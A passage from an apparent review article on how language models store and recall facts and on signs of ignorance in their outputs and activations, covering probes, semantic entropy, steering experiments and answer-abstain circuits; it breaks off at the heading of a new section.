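It is less clear whether the reversal curse is a failure of recall or of storage. GPT-5 answered direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and reversed questions for 74 per cent. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions and only fail to produce the answer. But a model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can check who formed that band, which requires only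 the forward link.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had learned in training to answer questions in both directions. The internal evidence was consistent with the models storing each fact as two separate entries rather than one that works both ways. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that storing a fact in both directions took as much capacity as storing two unrelated facts. If each direction is stored separately, a model that fails a reversed question may never have stored the reverse link, although WikiProfile counts this as a recall failure.

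The order in which a question is asked affects the headline figures a good deal. GPT-5 fails at least one of the four questions for 35 per cent of the facts it has encoded, but it misses only 17 per cent on direct questions alone, which follow the same order as the source.

### Answers that a model recognises but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts without a lead-in. They asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the right answer if it had not come up. They scored every candidate in several ways and measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities. Another came from a linear probe,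 a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned these answers itself.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. Of the eight possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three, and the probe did so in all eight.

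On average, the probe measured 40 per cent more knowledge than the best output-based score did, though the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. Excluding questions where the model generated the right answer in other words lowers this figure to 7.2 per cent. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

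However, recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. Picking the right author from 100 candidates takes 6.6 bits, while picking one from 100,000 takes 16.6 bits. A model that has stored only a writer's nationality and period might recognise the name without having enough information to generate it. The probe therefore shows that the parameters contain some information about the answer, but not necessarily the whole fact.

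Hints raise the same problem. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, whereas a random first token made the models worse. The right token corrected about two thirds of errors when it had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. A first token can give away much of a name, so the researchers also compared right beginnings with wrong ones of the same type and initial probability. The models continued the right beginnings more confidently, so at least part of the improvement came from what they had stored.

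Small models trained on invented facts give clearer evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two models the same 1,000 invented capitals in identical sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Beforehand, one model had seen other capitals in five forms, including questions and commands, while the other had seen them only as statements. Both models could complete the training sentences almost perfectly. Given a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the model that had seen five forms produced the right capital 97.7 per cent of the time, and the other never did.

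The second model had still stored the capitals. When Jang and colleagues replaced its activations just before the answer with those from the familiar sentence, its accuracy on the list entry rose from zero to 96 per cent. Training it four times as long on the capitals made no difference. Rewording a WikiProfile question had no significant effect on any of the 13 models, so large chat models have evidently learned the common ways of asking.

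Whether a model has stored a fact may depend on the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model relies on different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. A model could therefore hold a fact in a form that works for one task but not in the form another task needs.

### What thinking recovers

With thinking switched on, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the WikiProfile facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which cut the gap from 21 points to 12.5. GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

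Thinking can help models recall facts, though it is not obvious why, since a fact such as where a band played its first gig can't be deduced. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that can answer with or without thinking. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. Thinking increased the number of questions that the models answered correctly at least once. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled that number, so thinking produced correct answers that repeated sampling without it had missed.

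Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on a single attempt | SimpleQA Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Meaningless filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

Each additional token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. But too much filler was harmful, and on SimpleQA Verified the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

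The content of the model's thinking also matters, especially when the model has many attempts. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This worked better than filler of the same length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model answered Jitari Malla. Given the list of earlier kings, it correctly answered Birendra.

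Errors made this way can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 per cent of final answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was wrong. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

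Developers can also train models to recall facts better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models trained to reason don't, by default, make the best use of thinking on trivia questions, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, improves this. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), such training can make a model reliably give a right answer it used to give only rarely, without teaching it any new facts. The training works only if the model already produces the answer occasionally.

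### Facts that models almost never produce

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, conclude nearly the opposite, that the facts a model misses are mostly absent. They took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them little known outside the Arab world, and wrote a question about each in Arabic and in English. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered every question eight times. A fact counts as known if at least six of the eight answers are right, unknown if at most one is, and weak otherwise.

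Between 67 and 93 per cent of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Even in the most-viewed tenth, at least 58 per cent were unknown. These figures are slightly too high, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers. A larger model helped only a little. In the Gemma 4 family, going from 12 to 31 billion parameters raised the share of known facts in Arabic from 6.5 to 12.9 per cent, but more than 80 per cent remained unknown.

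Models from different families missed largely the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of facts by dividing the number of facts in both by the number in either. The overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones. They suggest that the models miss the same facts because all of them have the same gaps in their training text.

However, large sets overlap heavily by chance. If two models each missed a random 90 per cent of the facts, the overlap would be 0.82 between the sets of facts they missed and only 0.05 between the sets they knew. In Arabic, the measured overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times for known ones. Knowledge is therefore much less private than the paper's title suggests. Models could also miss the same facts because those facts are stored in all of them but hard to recall.

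The paper gives two further arguments that the unknown facts are absent. For 91 to 98 per cent of them, none of the eight answers was right. A linear probe could also distinguish known facts from those with no right answers before the model had generated anything, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 in the three models tested. But *Inside-Out* found evidence of stored answers that did not appear in 1,000 attempts, so eight attempts are a weak test. The probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, so it could give the same reading for an absent fact and a stored one that the model can't recall. Aijaz and colleagues themselves say that the distinction makes no practical difference, which is true for a user but not for a developer deciding how to improve the model.

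Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-120B used about twice as many tokens on unknown facts as on known ones, and in every model at least 98.8 per cent of the thinking tokens used on unknown facts led to a wrong answer. That percentage is weak evidence that thinking achieves little, because a fact counts as unknown only if nearly all of those same answers are wrong, which guarantees most of the result. More thinking did bring diminishing returns. Raising gpt-oss-120B's average thinking from 73 to 359 tokens increased the share of known facts in Arabic from 11.5 to 14.6 per cent, and raising it to 1,420 tokens added only 1.5 points more.

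Average accuracy is a fairer measure. Thinking raised Gemma 4 12B's average from 8.5 to 11.9 per cent in Arabic and from 12 to 15 per cent in English, relative gains of 40 and 25 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's relative gains were 35 and 25 per cent on its two sets of questions. Thinking helped both models about equally in proportion, but Gemma's accuracy was much lower to begin with.

The paper also simulates a system that avoids wrong answers by sampling one answer and continuing only if it is right. Wrong answers from Gemma 4 12B in Arabic fell from 90.3 to 1.6 per cent of questions, while accuracy fell only from 8.5 to 6.9 per cent. This check needs the answer key, so it can't prevent wrong answers to questions that have no key. A single answer is useful for labelling a data set, since a fact labelled unknown from one answer has a 91 to 97 per cent chance of getting the same label after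 all eight. The models' expressions of doubt were a poor substitute. Llama 3.1 8B hedged at least once on 51.5 per cent of its unknown facts in Arabic but on only 5 per cent in English.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used different facts and models. WikiProfile takes its facts from opening paragraphs and favors those that models are likely to have stored, while the Arabic collection covers part of the long tail. The largest model in the Arabic study has 120 billion parameters. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose sizes are secret, are probably much larger.

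Gemma 3 12B provides the closest link between the WikiProfile and Arabic studies, because it was tested on WikiProfile and is similar in size to the smaller models in the Arabic study. It failed to recall 76 per cent of the facts directly, but it had encoded slightly more than half of those and not the rest. A model of this size therefore lacks many fairly prominent facts altogether, and presumably a larger share of obscure ones.

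The tests also measure different things. Eight wrong answers to a plain question show that recall has failed, but Aijaz and colleagues never gave the models a lead-in, so by WikiProfile's standard they did not test encoding. A lead-in, however, may let a model infer a fact it never stored. A hundred words on a chemist's birthplace, training and early colleagues could narrow the possible universities to two or three, and a capable model might then guess the right one more than half the time.

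Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. By their test, Gemma 3 1B had encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so a weak model can't guess most answers from the lead-in. A stronger model would guess better, but the study does not measure how much better. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model completed a numbered list of American presidents and their terms of office after the researchers had filtered matching text out of its training data. The model had presumably learned the dates elsewhere, so completing the list was not evidence that it had stored that list.

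### How an experiment could separate them

A decisive experiment would train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy never sees any document stating a chosen set of rare facts. The experiment would then give both copies the lead-in test and the plain questions. If both complete a lead-in correctly, the model can infer the fact. If only the copy that saw the documents does, that copy has stored the fact, so a wrong answer to the plain question is a failure of recall. If neither does, the fact is probably absent, though *Inside-Out* suggests a probe might still find traces of it.

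*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar experiment on whole passages. The researchers found 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B had memorised, removed every exact copy from the training text, and tested whether a model trained on the rest could still complete them. Doing the same for facts would also mean removing every paraphrase, which is easier when only a handful of documents mention the fact. Kandpal and colleagues removed the documents relevant to the facts they tested, but asked only plain questions.

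Replacing real facts with invented ones would avoid the need for a second copy. If the training text gave Love and Money's bassist a randomly invented name, a model couldn't guess it from the lead-in, so a model that produced the name must have stored it. Researchers could also vary how many documents contain each invented detail to test two explanations for missed rare facts. Gu and colleagues propose that models fail to store them, while Smith and colleagues propose that models store them too weakly to retrieve.

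Researchers can't retrain GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, but they could estimate how often these models complete a fact by guessing if they used lead-ins about events after the models' training ended. They could also give the five open models lead-ins for the Arabic facts, since each fact comes with a supporting Wikipedia sentence. If Gemma 4 12B completed most of the facts it had failed to recall, but very few about later events, then most of the missed facts would be out of reach rather than absent.

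## Signs of ignorance in a model's activations and answers

If a model gives someone the wrong date for the Teton Dam, a warning that the answer is doubtful would help them, but having the right date stored somewhere in the model's parameters would not. Researchers have looked for warning signs in a model's output (its answers and their probabilities) and in its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a question.

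### Confidence in the output

One confidence score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It depends on the wording as well as the fact. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that give the same year but split it among "1976", "In 1976" and "It collapsed in 1976", so that each answer gets a low score.

Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), showed models their own answers and asked whether the answers were true. They used the probability of the reply "True" as a confidence score, called P(True). They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly, a score called P(IK), for "I know". The predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training but were less well calibrated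 on new ones.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, point out that this work used older, closed models and came without code. They asked six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to state their confidence as a percentage. On TriviaQA questions, the AUROC of these percentages ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.64. Larger models may judge themselves better. In a test described in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), models had to say whether sentences from their own earlier replies contained hallucinations, and Llama 3.3 70B did much better than Llama 3.1 8B.

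Models tend to overstate their confidence. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) compared stated confidence with a score based on how widely a model spreads its token probabilities. It used small, old models and three sets of questions, some of which have no definite answer. Stated confidence identified only 16 to 30 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 57 to 78 per cent for the probability-based score. On the answerable questions, stated confidence scored at least 95 per cent and the probability-based score 61 to 80 per cent.

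*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of wording by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread across groups.

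Suppose someone asks a model ten times in which year the Teton Dam collapsed. Five replies give 1976, in five different wordings, three give 1978 and two give 1972:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × log₂ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1978 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 1972 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.49 |

The semantic entropy is 1.49 bits. If all ten replies differed in wording and each counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if every reply gave the same year. A developer could have the model abstain whenever its semantic entropy exceeds a threshold such as one bit. The model would then abstain here, even though its most common answer, 1976, is correct.

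### Wrong answers that never vary

If the model replies "1978" all ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, exactly as it would be if all ten replies were right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind. They took a model's most probable answer and 15 random samples, and classed an error as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They then tested how well several signals separate errors from right answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. The ranges below cover all eight combinations:

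| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that never vary |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy drops from an excellent signal to a useless one. This nearly follows from its definition, because errors that never vary have an entropy of about zero and so can't look less certain than right answers. Token probability and P(True) also do much worse on these errors, which is more informative because neither depends on agreement among samples. The probe, which reads the model's activations at the end of the answer, holds up best, though its performance falls further when it is trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

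In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, while errors that varied became much rarer. Different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made them, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer only 9.6 per cent of the time.

Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to a second model and added a probe on that model's activations. This improved detection, but the method partly measures what the second model knows. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen itself.

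A model can make undetected errors even about facts that it can recall. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions about scientists that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong, even though it could recall the relevant facts in isolation. Semantic entropy detected these errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. Comparing the answers with full profiles of the scientists raised the AUROC to 0.93.

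### Reading activations before the answer begins

A linear probe can predict an error before the model has produced a single token of its answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave a model a question and recorded its activations at the question's last token. They then let the model answer, graded the answer, and repeated this for thousands of questions. For a given layer, they averaged the activations that preceded right answers and, separately, those that preceded wrong ones. The difference between the two averages, w, is a direction in the space of activations. A new question's score is how far its activation h lies along this direction, measured from the midpoint m of the two averages:

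score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 5) for right answers and (1, 3) for wrong ones. Then w is (1, 2) and m is (1.5, 4). An activation of (2, 4.5) scores (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2)/√5, or about 0.67. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer. The calculation is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers, and it does not change the model.

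The probe worked poorly in early layers and about as well as it ever would from the middle of the network onwards. It needed few examples. With 160 graded questions it was already reliable, and with 2,560 it matched a probe trained on 48,540. The researchers trained it on TriviaQA alone and then tested it on other subjects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC values were:

| Questions | Probe | Classifier that sees only the question | Stated confidence |
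|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The probe transferred to other factual questions but failed on mathematics, so what it detects has more to do with recall than with general difficulty. It also gave especially low scores to questions that a model answered with "I don't know".

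The signal can weaken when the model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 for gpt-oss-20B at its highest reasoning setting. A small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76, so the activations still held some information that the linear probe missed.

### Ruling out easier explanations

A probe may predict errors well without detecting anything about what the model has stored. If a model is weak on history, a probe can predict many of its errors just by identifying history questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) lists several shortcuts of this kind. A model gets half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so a probe can predict errors better by identifying that format. Some questions have several right answers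 but only one in the answer key, and a probe can learn in which topics right answers tend to be marked wrong.

They correct for this by measuring how well one can predict errors from the question alone and subtracting that from the probe's score. They conclude from this test that existing methods rely heavily on shortcuts. The correction may subtract too much, though. When a model knows little about a subject because it is obscure, information about the question overlaps with information about what the model knows, and the subtraction removes all of the overlap from the probe's score.

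Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment provides a similar check with a classifier that uses only a numerical summary of the question's text, including its length, topic and form. On TriviaQA, on which both were trained, the classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On new subjects the probe did better, for all six models on birth years and cities and for five of them on Olympic medals. (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues call the probe the best method on medals for every model, but for Qwen 2.5 7B it scored 0.59 and the classifier 0.62.) Activations therefore seem to contain useful information that the text alone does not.

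The probe might be detecting fame. With Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one with a very low score was the birth year of the British actor Jim Carter. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. A probe that only recognised famous names would produce much the same list.

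Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the role of popularity directly. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements taken from Wikidata, and sorted the errors by how strongly each depended on the subject's name. To measure this dependence, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt and recorded how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for right answers.

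One of their illustrations of an associated error is "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace, since Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text. If a model places the birth of the little-known Brenda Johnston in Portland, the name has contributed little and the error is unassociated. For Llama 3 8B, three signals separated these errors from right answers as follows:

| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
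|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views identified unassociated errors almost as well as the probe did, even though they contain no information about the model. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something and contain little information about whether what it recalls is true.

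Nearly all errors about rare entities are unassociated errors, the detectable kind. In the group of subjects with the fewest page views, 94 per cent of the answers were unassociated errors, 1 per cent associated errors and 5 per cent correct. In the most-viewed group, the shares were 34, 14 and 52 per cent. A rule of abstaining on every obscure subject would catch all the errors in the least-viewed group, but a model with good self-knowledge would also pick out the 5 per cent of obscure questions that it can answer. An AUROC that mixes obscure subjects with famous ones is a poor measure of that ability. The same caution applies to the probes' high AUROC on Arabic Wikipedia facts.

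The little evidence on obscure questions alone gives no sign that activations reveal more than the prompt does about which of them a model can answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe on activations with predictors that use only features of the prompt. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these predictors over all questions, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure ones. Both differences are within the noise, and the models were small, so the evidence is weak.

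Gains from activations are also small when the baseline is a model's outputs instead of its questions. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that activations added between 0.002 and 0.060 to the AUROC of output-based signals in a Qwen and a Llama model. The smallest gains came on a task where the other signals were already almost perfect. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), wrong answers tend to be longer, and answer length alone often matches more sophisticated detectors.

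Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would rule out length, topic and popularity as confounds. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this test to activations early in a model's reasoning. Once question difficulty was accounted for, these activations added little to predicting correctness across different questions, but they could still distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. The test doesn't work for a probe that reads activations before the answer begins, because every attempt at a question has the same activations at that point.

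For rare entities, reading that early may also miss part of the signal. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that for popular entities, signs of a right or wrong answer depend mostly on information flowing from the question. For less popular ones, they depend more on the answer the model has already generated.

### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe finds only a correlation, so to find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its replies change. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did this with sparse autoencoders. Because of superposition, each activation mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable concept.

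The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each direction in the dictionary, they took the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown entities on which it was active. They then looked for directions with a large difference in all four categories.

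They found one direction that was active for known entities of every type, such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another that was active for unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both directions were clearest in the middle layers. The direction for unknown entities was also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. They labeled entities as known or unknown by what each model could recall, so the directions track the model's recall, although that surely depends on how often the entity appeared in training.

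In the steering experiments, the researchers added a multiple of a direction d to the activation x at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

new x = x + αd

Adding the direction for unknown entities made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions and claim not to know about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known entities made refusals slightly less common. The model had at first declined to answer a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but with this change it made up an answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

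These interventions were large, with α about twice the length of a typical activation, and changes that large can have effects that never arise in normal use. A second experiment is more convincing because it adds nothing to the activations. Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write to the direction for unknown entities, and the model refused much less often. They had found this direction in the base model, before any chat training, and they suggest that chat training made use of a mechanism that already existed.

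The directions also affect recall. When a model retrieves a fact, early layers gather information about an entity at the last token of its name, and attention heads in later layers copy the relevant attribute to where the answer begins. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones. Adding the direction for unknown entities reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the direction for known entities increased it. A model that treats a name as unfamiliar therefore retrieves less about it. This might be one reason models fail to recall stored facts about rare entities, though the experiment did not test that.

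Recognising an entity doesn't guarantee a right answer, so the researchers also looked for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones when the model does not refuse. The best direction in an earlier Gemma model separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active in sentences about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

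### How a familiar name leads to a wrong answer

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) found a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of the steps. The paper breaks the model's activations into features, which resemble the directions from a sparse autoencoder, and estimates how strongly each feature influences the others.

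In one example, researchers prompted a model for the sport that Michael Batkin plays. When the name appeared in plain text for the model to continue, it answered pickleball. In a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. The chat format activates these features whatever the question, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names increase their activation further.

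If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "basketball". When the researchers strengthened the features for known entities in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the features for known answers in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

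This mechanism fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested detail. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known deep learning paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known entities were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they prevented a refusal. The paper was then a plausible guess because Karpathy works in that field. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

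A moderately obscure person may be riskier to ask about than a completely unknown one, because the mechanism responds to the name rather than to the fact being asked about. A model can recognise someone from a few mentions that never included that fact. Anthropic's evidence for this mechanism comes from a handful of prompts. Its researchers report that strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, whereas the corresponding change in Gemma 2 2B produced refusals almost every time. They needed very strong interventions to get clear effects, and believe they have identified only part of the mechanism.

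### Answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how the choice between answering and abstaining builds up from layer to layer. Just before a reply begins, a model gives every token a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. The researchers divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know", and all other tokens. For an input x, they define the commit-abstain margin as

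Δ(x) = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one question without a definite answer, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6 per cent of cases.

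The tests covered ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. The unanswerable questions in the first set have no definite answer. Those in the second come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in the third require several steps but lack a document needed for one of the steps. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

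The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward layer to find which parts of the network were responsible. They optimised all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They classed a component as promoting an answer if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. They call these components the commit-abstain circuit, which includes about 5 per cent of all components in a typical model.

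The components that promote an answer lie mostly in earlier layers. The margin in favour of answering over abstaining rises through roughly the first 80 per cent of the network. The components that promote abstention then reduce it, but often not by enough. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe these errors as a failure of control, since the model has the relevant signal but answers anyway.

Simply strengthening the abstention signal made the models more cautious but no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When the signal was amplified by a factor of up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but the share of answerable questions on which they abstained rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent.

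A small classifier trained on the circuit's activations chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81.4 per cent of test questions, 12.2 points more than the margin alone, and wrongly abstained on only 12.7 per cent of the answerable ones. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the choice of components matters. But an existing method that reads the model's full activations reached about 79 per cent, so most of the gain is available without identifying the circuit. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of only 0.53 on these questions.

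Unanswerable questions differ from obscure questions that have answers. A careful reader can tell from the text that "What is a happy life?" has no definite answer, or that a passage lacks the required information. But a reader can't tell from the question of where David Hibbett took his bachelor's degree whether a particular model has stored the answer. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study.

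Seo and colleagues raise the same objection to SelfAware, a set of questions that researchers often use to test models' self-knowledge. SelfAware labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable no matter how much the respondent knows about mountains. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier also improved results on SelfAware. This shows that the classifier can recognise a type of question in new data, but not whether it would work on obscure facts.

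### When only a probe can read the signal

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about likely errors, but the model may not use it. The probe also learns from thousands of answers that researchers have marked right or wrong. The activations may contain only something like "this name is unfamiliar", in which case the probe learned from the marked answers that unfamiliar names tend to go with wrong answers.

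The steering experiments go further by showing that a model's refusals depend on whether it recognises a name. In one version of their abstract, Ferrando and colleagues write that the directions suggest models might have self-knowledge, while in the conference version of *Do I Know This Entity?* they write that the directions show models can have it. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because recognising a name is only a rough guide to whether the model will get a particular fact right. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, so the signal that controls its refusals hardly affects what it says about itself.

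There may also be errors that no probe of the model could detect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its activations must represent that decision at some stage. But a model need not represent whether its answer is right, because that also depends on the world. If the training text has linked Obama to Chicago strongly enough, a model that names Chicago as his birthplace may process the question just as it would if the answer were right.

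Using the hidden signal requires access to the model's activations. A company that runs its own model can attach a probe and have the system abstain or run a search when the score is low, even if the model would otherwise have guessed. Outside researchers can't do this with closed models, so apart from Anthropic's study, the probing evidence comes from open models with at most about 70 billion parameters. People who see only the replies have to rely on the model's stated confidence. On trivia questions, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the same model.

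## Why models guess when they do not know

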